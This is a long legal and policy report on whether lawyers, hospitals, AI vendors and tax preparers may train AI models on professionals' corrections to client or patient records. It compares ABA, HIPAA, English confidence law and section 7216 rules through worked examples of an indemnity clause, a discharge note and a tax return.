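The UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* notes that ABA opinions are advisory. State regulators may therefore depart from them. Opinion 512 also bases its conclusion on "today's" self-learning tools and says that later guidance is expected to update it. Business accounts now usually have training turned off, and bar bodies disagree about whether a lawyer who uses one still needs the client's consent.

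Steve Leben, a law professor and former appellate judge, takes the most permissive view. In *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, he argues that lawyers have read Opinion 512 too broadly. The opinion requires client consent for tools whose design could lead to disclosure, and he thinks this excludes tools with suitable limits on training, storage and access. He compares such tools to unencrypted email, which the ABA allowed lawyers to send without asking clients in 1999. Email providers' administrators could read the messages, but the ABA accepted this because law and company policy limited when they could do so. Leben reasons that such limited access either doesn't count as revealing information or has the client's implied authorisation.

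Leben is also concerned about cost. A comment to Rule 1.6 lists five factors for judging whether a lawyer has made reasonable efforts to protect information: its sensitivity, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, the cost of those safeguards, how hard they are to implement, and how much they would hamper the lawyer's work. Opinion 512 leaves out cost. Leben thinks a solo lawyer with a paid consumer account whose terms rule out training may have made reasonable efforts, even if a large firm could buy something safer.

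The Illinois ARDC reaches a similar result more cautiously. It notes that regulators have not typically required informed consent when a lawyer processes client information through an outside vendor, and finds it plausible that the same should hold for AI. For ordinary confidential information in a business-grade tool, it encourages lawyers to give clients notice and a chance to opt out. For medical records and other sensitive personal information, it suggests stronger safeguards, informed consent or both. For public and consumer tools, it considers consent generally prudent even when the lawyer has de-identified the information.

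Guidance from the Washington State and California bars directs lawyers to consider how a vendor handles data, whatever the account is called. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) says that a vendor's promise of confidentiality is not enough on its own. Lawyers must read the terms, find out whether the vendor uses the data for other purposes such as training, and decide whether those purposes are compatible with the duty of confidentiality. Sensitive matters may still call for consent. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids lawyers to enter confidential information into a tool that may present material risks to confidentiality or security, unless the client gives informed consent. Under that test, a ban on training removes one risk, but careless storage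 could still make consent necessary. California's bar is also considering changes to the conduct rules to address AI.

West Virginia's guidance is the strictest. Its disciplinary board advised in June 2024 that lawyers should get clients' written consent before using AI tools at all, according to Internet For Lawyers' survey of American guidance, *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026). In February 2025, Oregon's bar asked lawyers to consult clients first only if the representation required it.

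Some of this disagreement is about what lawyers should tell their clients. Muchman notes that a lawyer may have to tell a client about AI under the separate duty of communication even when Rule 1.6 does not require consent. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, likewise put consent and confidentiality under separate headings.

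All of these positions are less favorable to a provider that trains on users' messages. Leben's comparison with email works because an administrator who inspects a message does so to keep the service running. A provider that trains on the message uses it to benefit other customers, which is not incidental to serving Tarnbrook. Under Washington's test, some training might be compatible with confidentiality, but the lawyer has to establish that it is. A lawyer who relies on a ban on training must also avoid the feedback button, because using it can override the ban.

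### Hypotheticals and email lists

A lawyer could avoid the problem by removing whatever makes a correction confidential. Lawyers have long done something similar when they ask colleagues at other firms for advice. A comment to Rule 1.6 lets them discuss a client's matter as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out "the identity of the client or the situation involved". Removing the client's name is therefore not enough if someone could recognise the events.

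In 1998 an ABA committee decided that a lawyer may generally consult a lawyer at another firm, in anonymised or hypothetical terms, without asking the client. The permission assumed that the colleague had no conflict of interest and would keep the matter secret, and it did not cover privileged or damaging information. Opinion 511, which the committee later revised as 511R, did not extend this permission to email lists, where lawyers post questions to hundreds of others. A lawyer who posts to a list does not know who will read the message, cannot hold readers to secrecy, and might be writing to the other side's lawyers.

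A provider under a strict contract resembles the trusted colleague in some ways, but the users of a model trained on the correction are much more like the readers of an email list. They are strangers who have promised Tarnbrook nothing, and they may include Corvane's lawyers. The 1998 permission also depended on the consultation helping the client, so it is a poor precedent for donating training data. A provider has to rely instead on the narrower point that a sufficiently abstract correction reveals nothing.

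Opinion 511 offers some practical guidance on how abstract a lawyer's question should be. A general request for cases on whether police may search a dustbin outside a house without a warrant is less likely to expose a client than the exact facts of one search. But even the general request is a disclosure if readers who know who asked can guess the client. The risk grows when the facts are unusual, the press is covering the case, the lawyer has only one client, or the readers belong to a small legal community. The committee asks whether a reader could make the inference "then or later", so a hypothetical that is safe at first can become unsafe if later news lets readers identify the client.

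For corrections, this means that the provider should separate the text from the account it came from. An edit to a pump supplier's indemnity does not identify anyone on its own, but a reader could trace it to Tarnbrook if it were labelled with the name of a small firm known to act for Tarnbrook. The same reasoning also favours scoring rules over whole edits, because a lawyer could post a general rule about caps to an email list without exposing Tarnbrook.

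Minnesota is less strict. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board declined to follow Opinion 511R in its *Lawyer Confidentiality Obligations When Communicating on Listservs* (2025). Minnesota's rule lets a lawyer reveal information that is not privileged if the client has not asked for secrecy and the lawyer reasonably believes that disclosure would be neither embarrassing nor likely to harm the client. A Minnesota lawyer could therefore share a routine clause with the client's name still on it. The comment about Rotterdam would also fail this test, because it was privileged at least when the lawyer wrote it, and disclosing it would plainly harm the client.

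### A private model trained on every edit

The hardest case is a firm that trains a model on all its own lawyers' edits, runs it on its own computers and lets nobody else use it, so no provider receives anything. The firm seems to be doing what law firms have always done. The Model Rules let lawyers in a firm share client information in the course of the firm's practice unless a client has restricted it, and section 60 lets them use what they learned from one client to serve another.

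Opinion 512 still requires the client's consent, since its argument expressly covers tools that only one firm uses. Zuva objects that this is inconsistent, because most large firms let their lawyers search nearly all past documents and adapt an old client's contract for a new one without asking the old client. The chief information officer of one very large firm told Zuva that clients occasionally ask the firm not to share their documents internally, and that it generally refuses. It is not obvious why a lawyer may use an old contract as a model but an AI may not.

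Zuva sells AI software, though it says its business was largely outside the law-firm market when it wrote this. The objection is a good one for ordinary contracts, but a trained model differs from a folder of old contracts in a few ways. A lawyer who opens an old contract can see whose it is and knows to remove the client's details, but a model's output doesn't show which client's information it contains. The firm can also lock a folder when it sets up an ethical wall, even years after the lawyers wrote the documents. If the model has already been trained on the folder, the firm would have to retrain it without those documents or keep the lawyers on the other side of the wall from using it.

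Conflicts of interest create another difference. If a customer wanted to sue Tarnbrook over its pumps, the lawyer who knows about Rotterdam generally could not act for the customer, which would keep that lawyer's knowledge out of the case. But any colleagues who acted for the customer could still use a model trained on the lawyer's edits.

Lawyers can be disciplined for using a client's confidences against her even when no AI is involved. The chapter on Washington's rules describes a lawyer, McMurray, who defended a woman on a drink-driving charge and learned about her marriage and her relationship with another man. He later defended that man against her accusation of assault and used what she had told him as his client to attack her testimony. The court suspended McMurray for two months. Unlike McMurray, a lawyer who took a hint from a model might not know where the information came from,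 but the Washington State Bar Association warns that a lawyer can breach the duty of confidentiality without intending to reveal anything, if the act that revealed the information was deliberate.

Giving an AI agent access to the firm's documents instead of training the model would not necessarily be safer. California's guidance warns that a poorly configured agent may disclose information across matters, and an agent that can open the insurer's letter can quote it exactly. The firm could at least change the agent's permissions when it sets up an ethical wall.

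The firm's position is strongest if it trains mainly on general drafting choices and removes facts that make the edits traceable. It should also exclude matters behind ethical walls, matters restricted by a client or court, and notes from consultations with people who never became clients. An American firm that did all this would have a respectable argument that it was only reusing its own experience. It would still be safer to ask current clients for consent, in terms specific enough to satisfy Opinion 512, and to leave out the files of former clients it cannot reach. These precautions matter more for an English firm, because a former client whose confidential information went into training could object that the use benefited only the firm and its new clients.

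All of this assumes that only the firm uses the model. If the firm licensed the model to others, it could no longer rely on colleagues' freedom to share information, and the income would look like profit made outside the practice of law.

### The edited clause

In most states, Tarnbrook's lawyer probably does not need specific consent to draft the indemnity in a business-grade tool that does not train on it. Notifying Tarnbrook is still sensible, and West Virginia's board would want written consent. The comment about Rotterdam is sensitive enough that a careful lawyer would keep it out of the tool or ask Tarnbrook first.

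If the provider wants to train on the full correction, the lawyer needs Tarnbrook's informed consent. Without it, the lawyer can offer only a version that omits the names and the £2 million figure. That version would describe a promise to cover third-party claims for injury or property damage caused by a defect, up to a fixed total. Many suppliers' contracts contain a similar promise, so nobody could trace it to Tarnbrook, and training on it would not disadvantage the company.

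The comment's general advice on caps can be shared along with the clause for the same reason. The sentence about Rotterdam cannot be shared even if Tarnbrook's name is removed, because a buyer of industrial pumps who had heard rumours of failing seals there would recognise the situation and learn that the insurer had taken it seriously enough to cut the supplier's cover.

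## Medical confidentiality

The doctor who corrected Ms R.'s discharge note owes her much the same confidentiality that Tarnbrook's lawyer owes Tarnbrook, but the doctor's duty has wider exceptions. Hospitals have long used patients' records for billing, audits and teaching as well as treatment, and health law generally lets them do so without asking each patient. Much of the argument about training AI on medical corrections is therefore about whether training should count as one of these accepted uses.

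### What doctors promise

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, has doctors pledge in its Declaration of Geneva to respect a patient's secrets "even after the patient has died". Its Declaration of Taipei covers health databases used for purposes beyond the patient's own care. Under that declaration, consent to an open-ended database is valid only if patients know about any commercial use and know that they may be unable to withdraw once nobody can link the data to them. A patient whose record was used to train a model would have similar difficulty withdrawing.

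The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, assumes that patients agree to have their information shared for their own care. It extends this implied consent to local clinical audit, in which the team that provided the care checks the quality of that care, as long as patients can find out about the audit and have not objected. For most other purposes, a doctor should use anonymised information where practicable, and otherwise needs explicit consent or a legal justification.

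The American Medical Association (AMA) has an ethics opinion on companies that collect data from medical records, written with drug marketing in mind. The AMA says doctors who give a company patient information for commercial purposes should de-identify it and tell each patient the purpose. The second condition is stricter than American law, which lets a hospital share de-identified records without telling the patients.

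### Uses that HIPAA permits

The main American rules on medical privacy come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. They bind *covered entities*, which are health insurers, claims clearinghouses and most providers of care, and they protect identifiable health information, called *protected health information* (PHI). A covered entity may not use or disclose PHI unless the rules permit or require it, according to the general rule in J. J. Keller's *§164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026). Because this rule covers use as well as disclosure, a hospital that trains a model on PHI needs a basis in the rules even if it never shares the data.

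An organisation covered by HIPAA does not need the patient's permission to use protected health information (PHI) for treatment, payment or "health care operations". Most other uses require an *authorisation*, a signed form in which the patient agrees to a specific use by specific recipients. The patient can later revoke it.

Training on the corrected note is not treatment of Ms R., who has gone home, so the hospital would have to classify it as a health care operation. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes "quality assessment and improvement activities" among these operations, provided that generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting studies. An investigation designed to produce such knowledge is research. A hospital that studies its doctors' corrections to find out why its AI keeps recommending unsafe antibiotics is doing quality improvement. If the same team studied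 how language models in general learn from medical edits, it would be doing research, and would need either patients' authorisations or a waiver from a review board. The board can grant a waiver if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research would be impracticable without it.

When the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was drafting the HIPAA privacy rules, some commenters asked it to exclude quality improvement and internal research from the definition of research. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* records that HHS decided to follow the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. The current definition contains neither exclusion, so whether a project counts as research still depends on its purpose.

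Product development does not fit neatly on either side, because a company that trains a better note-writer may have no interest in generalisable knowledge. But that does not make its work a health care operation, since the definition covers activities "of the covered entity", and only so far as they relate to its functions as a provider or insurer. The vendor's best argument is that the hospital will benefit from the next version, but that could be said of nearly anything a supplier does with its customers' data, and accepting it would remove most of the limit. It is more natural to distinguish a model trained to improve this hospital's notes from one trained to sell to other hospitals.

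HIPAA also lets a hospital share PHI for some of another organisation's operations, such as quality reviews. Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* recounts that HHS added this permission after complaints that the first version of the rule, which required authorisation, would impede quality and accreditation work. The permission doesn't cover sharing with a software company, because the recipient must be a covered entity that has or had its own relationship with the patient.

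Even when training counts as a health care operation, the hospital must limit the PHI it uses to the minimum necessary. Training the model requires the porphyria, the antibiotic and the doctor's change, but not Ms R.'s wedding and probably not her job.

### Students and models

The list of operations also includes training programmes in which "students, trainees, or practitioners in areas of health care" learn under supervision. A hospital can therefore show Ms R.'s note to a junior doctor to teach prescribing, without asking her. One could argue that it can show the note to a model for the same reason.

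The wording of HIPAA's definition of "health care operations" counts against treating the training of a language model as one of the training programmes it covers. The learners must be practising or improving "their skills as health care providers", and a language model is not a health care provider, at least in HIPAA's sense of the term. The definition also mentions training of "non-health care professionals", but that phrase most naturally means people such as billing clerks. Both phrases appear in a paragraph about the competence, licensing and certification of people who work in health care.

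The purpose of the allowance gives the comparison slightly more support. A junior doctor who learns from Ms R. to avoid sulfonamides in porphyria will use the lesson for decades, often at other hospitals, and nobody thinks this breaches Ms R.'s confidence. If a model kept only the lesson, objecting more strongly would be odd. But the junior doctor is personally bound to keep the rest of what she read secret, and can be disciplined if she doesn't. Unlike a model, she also cannot be copied and installed in a thousand clinics. In any case, a hospital has little reason to rely on this stretched reading, because quality improvement is a better justification for training its own model. Neither justification covers a vendor's general product.

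### What a vendor may do as a business associate

Hospitals rarely build their own AI. A vendor that handles PHI on a hospital's behalf is a *business associate*. According to HHS's *Business Associates*, the hospital must have a contract with the vendor, and the vendor may use PHI only as the contract permits or the law requires.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the contract may not authorise a use that would be a violation if the hospital did it. A vendor can therefore train a model on a hospital's corrections to improve that hospital's notes, because the hospital could do so itself. This limit has two exceptions, and vendors might try to fit product training into either.

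The contract may let the vendor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", but the rule allows this only "if necessary", as Bricker Graydon shows. The phrase seems better suited to keeping accounts or investigating a security fault. A generous reading could include improving the vendor's products, but a company can run its business properly without training its next model on Ms R's PHI.

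The other exception is *data aggregation*, in which the vendor combines PHI from several covered entities to permit analyses relating to their operations. A comparison of how often doctors at ten hospitals correct the AI's drug recommendations would fit well. A shared model trained for those ten hospitals is harder to classify, because it is a product and the definition refers to "data analyses". Selling the model to an eleventh hospital, which contributed no data, goes beyond the operations of the original ten.

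The remaining permission, de-identification, is the most useful to a vendor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), a hospital may give PHI to a business associate to create de-identified information "whether or not" the hospital will use the result, so the vendor can be the only one to benefit. Under HHS's guidance, however, de-identifying a record is itself a use of PHI. Since a business associate may use PHI only as its contract allows, a vendor whose contract does not mention de-identification may not do it for its own purposes.

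If the contract allows the vendor to de-identify records and the result meets HIPAA's standard, HIPAA lets the vendor train on the de-identified records, sell them or keep them indefinitely. A hospital that wants to keep control of its doctors' corrections therefore has to agree on a contract, before any de-identification, that limits what the vendor may do with them afterwards.

### When payment makes a transfer a sale

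A vendor might offer the hospital a discount in return for its doctors' corrections. If the corrections are identifiable, this would very probably be a sale of PHI under HIPAA. A disclosure of PHI is a sale if the hospital directly or indirectly receives remuneration for it from the recipient, and each patient must sign an authorisation which states that the hospital is being paid. HHS's 2013 commentary, which accompanies the rule in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, counts benefits in kind as remuneration. It also counts a licence or access to the data as a sale, even if the hospital keeps ownership.

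The rule has exceptions. The hospital can pay a business associate to work on its behalf, which is how it buys the note-writing tool. It can also accept a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending data for research, but a review board's approval does not let it profit from identifiable records. The rule does not cover properly de-identified corrections, since they are no longer PHI, so the hospital may sell them for whatever a developer will pay.

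*Dinerstein v. Google* tested whether access to AI models can count as payment for patient records. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of patient records for research on predicting events such as readmissions. The university had removed names but left in dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. In return for the records, it received a lasting licence to use the resulting models for its own research. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued the university and Google in 2019, arguing among other things that the university had sold his records. He pointed out that Google also held location data that could show when someone had visited the hospital.

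In 2020 the district judge, Rebecca Pallmeyer, accepted that the licence could count as remuneration, but dismissed the claim because Dinerstein had not alleged an economic loss. In 2023 the appeals court held that he could not sue at all, because he had suffered no concrete injury. Google had promised not to identify patients, and he had not alleged that it tried to identify him. The case is therefore weak authority for the view that such an exchange is lawful. A hospital that gives a vendor identifiable corrections in return for free use of the improved model should take seriously Pallmeyer's view that a licence could count as remuneration.

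### Recordings and edits

Makers of AI note-taking tools, often called AI scribes, have an unusually complete record of each correction. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes how one such tool, DAX, records a visit and drafts a summary, which the doctor edits and adds to before it goes into the chart. The vendor can compare what the patient said, what the AI wrote and what the doctor changed. The recording makes the edit much more useful because it may show whether the doctor fixed an error or merely preferred another phrase. But the record behind each correction then includes everything said in the room. Abridge treats clinicians' edits as passive feedback, and press accounts describe the training data for its new model as de-identified.

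Patients have begun to sue hospitals over these recordings. Jose Saucedo discovered from his medical notes that a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego had recorded his July 2025 appointment. According to KPBS (2025), his lawsuit alleges that Abridge's app sent the audio to the company's servers, where employees could review it, and that patients had no chance to refuse. It also alleges that Abridge inserted statements into charts saying that patients had consented when they had not. Saucedo wants to represent other patients too, and the suit invokes a California law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to a newspaper report carried by ArcaMax. Sharp said that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but would not comment on the case.

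The false consent entries, if Saucedo can prove them, are directly relevant to training AI on doctors' corrections. A doctor who deletes a false "patient consented to recording" from a draft has made an edit that is very useful for training. If the doctor doesn't notice the sentence, a system that treats unedited text as approved will learn to write it again.

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, which regulators enforce, so their lawyers rely on other laws. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) describes a California suit against Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services over Abridge, an AI note-taking platform. The suit invokes state and federal wiretapping law and the state's medical confidentiality statute, among others. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the case concerns the recording itself as well as what happened to the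 data. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar suit in Pennsylvania. A hospital could lose such a case even if it trained no AI on the recordings, or win by showing that patients agreed to be recorded, without having to show that they agreed to training.

A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio bears more directly on training. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports allegations that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products, and that the hospital left this out when it sought some parents' consent. The complaint calls the families' disclosures "raw materials". The parent who brought the case says nobody told her family about the tool. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says it uses secure tools that comply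 with HIPAA. Even if it does, that may not answer the complaint, because HIPAA lets a vendor train on de-identified records without telling the family, and the parent objects largely to not being told.

In August 2026, a Washington State trial court ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a clinic could refuse to give a patient, Gail Raphael, the scribe recording of her online appointment, in which her doctor had withdrawn from her care. State law gives patients access to their recorded health information unless it is "solely" for administrative or certain other purposes. The court held that helping a doctor write a note is an administrative purpose. The AMA and two state associations had supported the clinic, arguing that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgement.

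The ruling helps hospitals that use recordings only to write notes. It may help less if a hospital's vendor also trains AI on the recordings, because they would then no longer be solely for the hospital's internal use.

Official guidance has been slower to arrive. In January 2025 HHS proposed security rules that would expressly protect electronic PHI in AI training data and require hospitals and vendors to keep an inventory of their AI software. CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) reported that the final version was scheduled for May 2026. These rules would govern how securely a vendor must keep the corrections, but not which ones it may train on.

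### Anonymised prescriptions in England

Doctors and pharmacists in England owe patients a duty of confidence developed by judges, and data-protection law also applies. England has no single statute like HIPAA. PSNC's *Briefing on Confidentiality, Data protection and Human Rights* (2008) tells pharmacists that patients are entitled to expect the health service to use their records to support their care. Using identifiable information for another purpose generally requires explicit consent, a strong public interest or a statutory basis. For example, section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows officials to approve the use of confidential records for medical purposes, including research, when asking patients for consent is impracticable.

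The leading case on anonymised records is *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics*. Source Informatics wanted to tell drug companies what individual family doctors prescribed, to help them target their marketing, and offered pharmacists £150 a year for the data. Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence* explains that the pharmacists' databases held the names of the doctor and patient, the drug, the quantity and the date, and that the pharmacists left out anything that would identify the patient. The commercial value lay in the doctors' decisions, much as it does in a corrected discharge note.

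The Department of Health advised that the scheme breached confidence even with anonymous data, because patients had handed over their prescriptions only to get their medicine. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 1999. It reasoned that the duty of confidence rests on good faith towards the patient, and that in such a case the law protects only the patient's privacy. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), patients do not own the information on a prescription form and cannot decide what others do with it, as long as their privacy is not at risk. The court thought the scheme would not trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience, because nobody would learn who the patients were.

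The government asked for permission to appeal to the House of Lords. In April 2000 a health minister told Parliament that "effectively anonymised" data were no longer confidential (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 April 2000 vol 348 c462W*).

In *Conceptualising Privacy in Relation to Medical Research Values*, Beyleveld objects that the court's idea of privacy is too narrow. He argues that under the European Convention on Human Rights any use of sensitive personal data without explicit consent engages the right to private life, so the user has to justify it. He also points out that the judges seemed willing to let pharmacists use a prescription even if the patient had expressly refused. He thinks patients may stop being candid if they can't trust doctors to avoid uses they would object to, which damages both treatment and research.

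This is a serious objection to the court's reasoning, particularly about a patient who refuses consent. The result may still have been right, since disclosing harmless statistics might well have been justified. For corrections, the kind of data involved seems a more important limit on the case. The pharmacists passed on a few standard fields, which the company aggregated. A discharge note explains why one woman was ill and why her doctor changed a drug, so removing her name does much less to conceal her identity. A developer can rely on *Source Informatics* only after showing that the note is anonymous.

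### Royal Free and Foresight

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The app applied a fixed formula and did not learn from the records. The trust argued that patients had given implied consent because the app was for their care. Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian for health, rejected this argument because testing an app's safety is not direct care. Training a model on corrections is even further from direct care, since the model may not be used to treat any of the patients concerned.

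Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information, a separate wrong that depends on whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy. He claimed damages for all 1.6 million patients (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). Every member of the group must have the same interest in such a claim, so Prismall had to leave out each patient's individual circumstances and rely on the minimum facts common to them all. The Court of Appeal held in December 2024 that a claim on this basis had no real prospect of success, because not every patient could show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information the trust had passed on. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) quotes the court as saying that such group claims would always be "very difficult to bring".

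*Prismall* thus makes it harder for a large group of patients to sue over training data, but it does not make the training lawful. Ms R. would do better suing alone, because she could rely on her rare diagnosis and on what a reader in Ardvale could work out, details that a group claim has to leave out.

Doctors can also object on patients' behalf. Foresight is a model that predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, inside a secure NHS computing environment. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the researchers built Foresight on Meta's Llama 2. The article also reports experts' warnings that even anonymised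 health records can keep enough detail to identify people.

The GPs whose records were involved said they had provided them for Covid-19 research and had not known about the AI. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, said in RCGP (2025) that doctors wanted to be sure nobody used the data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project and still lists it as paused on its page. There it presents Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which would fit the original purpose. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the data-protection regulator that NHS England could not produce records showing it had followed its own approval process.

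*Source Informatics* suggests that training on the records breached no confidence if they were effectively anonymous. The project still stopped because the doctors who supplied the records had agreed to a narrower purpose. Hospital staff could raise the same objection if their hospital collects corrections to check its AI and later decides to train on them.

### The corrected discharge note

The answers for Ms R.'s note depend mainly on whose model it is and whether she remains identifiable. The table does not cover data-protection law, which applies separately in England.

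| Use of the note | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital trains a model for its own notes, with Ms R. identifiable | Probably allowed without her authorisation, as quality improvement, with the minimum necessary detail | Probably needs her explicit consent or official approval, because training goes beyond care and ordinary audit |
| The vendor trains a model for that hospital alone, with Ms R. identifiable | Allowed on the same terms if the contract covers it | Same as for the hospital |
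| The vendor trains its general product, with Ms R. identifiable | Needs her authorisation, which must mention any payment to the hospital | Needs her explicit consent, since official approval for a commercial product seems unlikely |
| The vendor trains its general product on an anonymised version | Allowed if the contract lets the vendor de-identify records for its own use | No breach of confidence under *Source Informatics*, if nobody can identify her |

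An American hospital that trains its own model should still write down its reasons before it starts. If it later licenses the model to other hospitals, a record that the training was meant to fix the hospital's own prescribing errors would support its claim that it was improving care. That record would not settle whether licensing the model passes on any of Ms R.'s information.

For the vendor's general product, removing her initial, age, job, town and admission date is not enough. The comment about her wedding should go too, because a guest who knew she had been in hospital could recognise the story. The diagnosis has to stay for the correction to make sense, so the record should not show which hospital it came from. The vendor could avoid the problem by writing a new case about an invented patient with porphyria and a urinary infection. The danger of sulfonamides in porphyria is standard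 medical knowledge, so the vendor would only need to learn from Ms R.'s note that its AI had missed the danger.

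## Secrecy in tax, accounting and therapy, and Europe's criminal secrecy laws

An American vendor that properly de-identifies Ms R.'s discharge note may train on it without asking her, but a maker of tax software could not rely on de-identification to do the same with her tax return. Federal tax law limits how a preparer uses a client's information as well as whom the preparer tells, and those limits still apply after the client's name is removed.

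### American tax returns

Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax return preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose or use a client's information for anything except preparing a return, unless the client consents in writing or an exception applies. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both. Section 6713 adds a civil penalty of $250 for each disclosure or use, up to $10,000 a year, even if the preparer was not reckless.

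Suppose an AI drafts a tax return for Mr Hale, a piano tuner, and deducts the whole cost of running his van. The preparer checking the draft cuts the deduction to 70% and comments that Mr Hale also drives his children to school in the van. The edit and the facts behind it are protected, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalty for disclosure or use of tax return information* covers whatever a preparer "derives or generates" from what the client supplied. One commenter objected that the statute protects only what clients hand over. The Treasury replied in the Federal Register (2008) that excluding the deductions and tax bills that preparers calculate would frustrate the statute's purpose.

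"Use" is just as broad. If a preparer sees from a return that a client could pay into a retirement account, and so asks whether he wants to, the preparer has used the client's information. If that question is a use, training a model on Mr Hale's return certainly is. Taylor (2023) concludes in *When Is Consent Enough?* that building an AI platform on return data involves repeated disclosures and uses throughout the platform's life. He thinks a firm that moves the data into a platform only it controls may not be disclosing the data but would still be using it.

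The AI provider can commit the offence too, because the regulations count developers of tax software as preparers, along with contractors who receive return information to program or test that software. But section 7216 does not bind a recipient who is not a preparer. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, TaxAct, TaxSlayer and H&R Block shared customers' approximate incomes and refunds with Meta, which used the data for advertising and to train its AI algorithms. On the Treasury's reading, the statute would apply to the tax companies in such a case but not to a recipient like Meta.

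### Consent in 12-point type

For individual taxpayers, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2013-14* (2013) prescribes the form of consent down to the size of the type. If the preparer wanted to send Mr Hale's correction to a provider for training, the consent would have to meet these conditions:

- It is a separate document about that disclosure alone, in at least 12-point type if on paper. Any consent to the preparer's own use goes in another document.
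- It names the preparer, Mr Hale and the recipient, and specifies the information and the purpose.
- It includes the IRS's own wording, which warns that federal law may not protect the information once the preparer has disclosed it.
- Mr Hale signs it before the disclosure. A box that he must untick does not count.
- It lasts for one year unless he specifies another period.

The preparer also cannot refuse to do a client's return because the client declines to consent. In one IRS example, a program won't run until the user accepts a privacy statement, and the IRS treats that consent as invalid. The opt-out settings on consumer chatbots would not be valid consent either. Businesses get less protection, because a company can consent in an engagement letter that covers the purpose, the recipient and the information.

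These rules work better for mailing lists than for AI models. A preparer can stop using a list when the year ends, but a model will already have learned from the correction, and the rules do not cover what should happen to the model then. Taylor adds that it is hard to draft a consent for continual disclosures to parties nobody can yet name. Clients may not understand even simpler requests. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) complains that tax software asks people to approve uses of their data that would take months of investigation to understand.

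### Is a model a statistical compilation?

The most promising exception lets preparers produce statistical compilations from clients' returns without consent. In the 2008 rulemaking, a commenter asked the Treasury to allow analysis of customers' activity to improve services, and the Treasury pointed to this exception. A provider could argue that training is a statistical process that reduces thousands of returns to a set of numbers.

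The conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permissible disclosures or uses without consent of the taxpayer*:

1. The compilation must directly serve the management or support of the preparer's own tax preparation business, or genuine research or policy discussion about taxation.
2. The preparer may show it to others only for those purposes, only if it is anonymous, and only if no figure in it combines fewer than ten returns.
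3. The preparer may not sell it or exchange it for value, except along with the tax business itself.

A firm that trains a model to prepare its own clients' returns could meet all three, but it would have difficulty showing that the model is a "compilation". The regulations' examples are figures such as the number of corporate returns a firm prepared or its clients' average refund, and a language model is very different from these. If the model can repeat that a piano tuner deducted 70% of the cost of his van, it contains a figure from a single return.

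A provider that trains its general product has more trouble relying on the exception. The exception applies only if the model is a compilation, and charging other firms to use a compilation looks like exchanging it for value.

Anonymising tax return data doesn't remove the legal restrictions on it. In the Federal Register (2012), the Treasury rejected a commenter's request to exempt anonymous compilations from all restrictions, partly because someone could design a compilation that still identified a particular taxpayer. The Professions Cloud's *AI Companies Want to Buy Your Firm's Data* (2026) reports that data brokers now pay accounting firms for records to train AI, and argues that section 7216 bars the sale of return data even after anonymisation. That seems right, because the definition of return information doesn't depend on whether anyone can identify the client.

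The exception for contractors is narrower but fits some training better. A firm may give return information to a contractor for the "programming, maintenance, repair, testing, or procurement" of tax software, to the extent necessary for the contracted service. Every recipient must first get written notice of the penalties. A provider hired to train a model for that firm alone could reasonably call the work programming. Training the provider's general product is not necessary for serving the firm, and the necessity requirement would mean little if the two companies could meet it by writing that training into the contract.

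Hospitals can defend some training as quality improvement, but the rules for tax firms are much stricter. Only lawyers, accountants and certain other tax professionals may carry out a quality review, and they may use what they gather only for that review. Accountants may also take one client's information into account when serving another, if it is relevant and they need it to do the work properly. In the regulations' example, an accountant preparing an executive's return finds signs of kickbacks and alerts a colleague who is auditing the executive's company. The colleague needs the information for a particular audit, whereas a firm trains a model for future work, including for clients it may not have yet.

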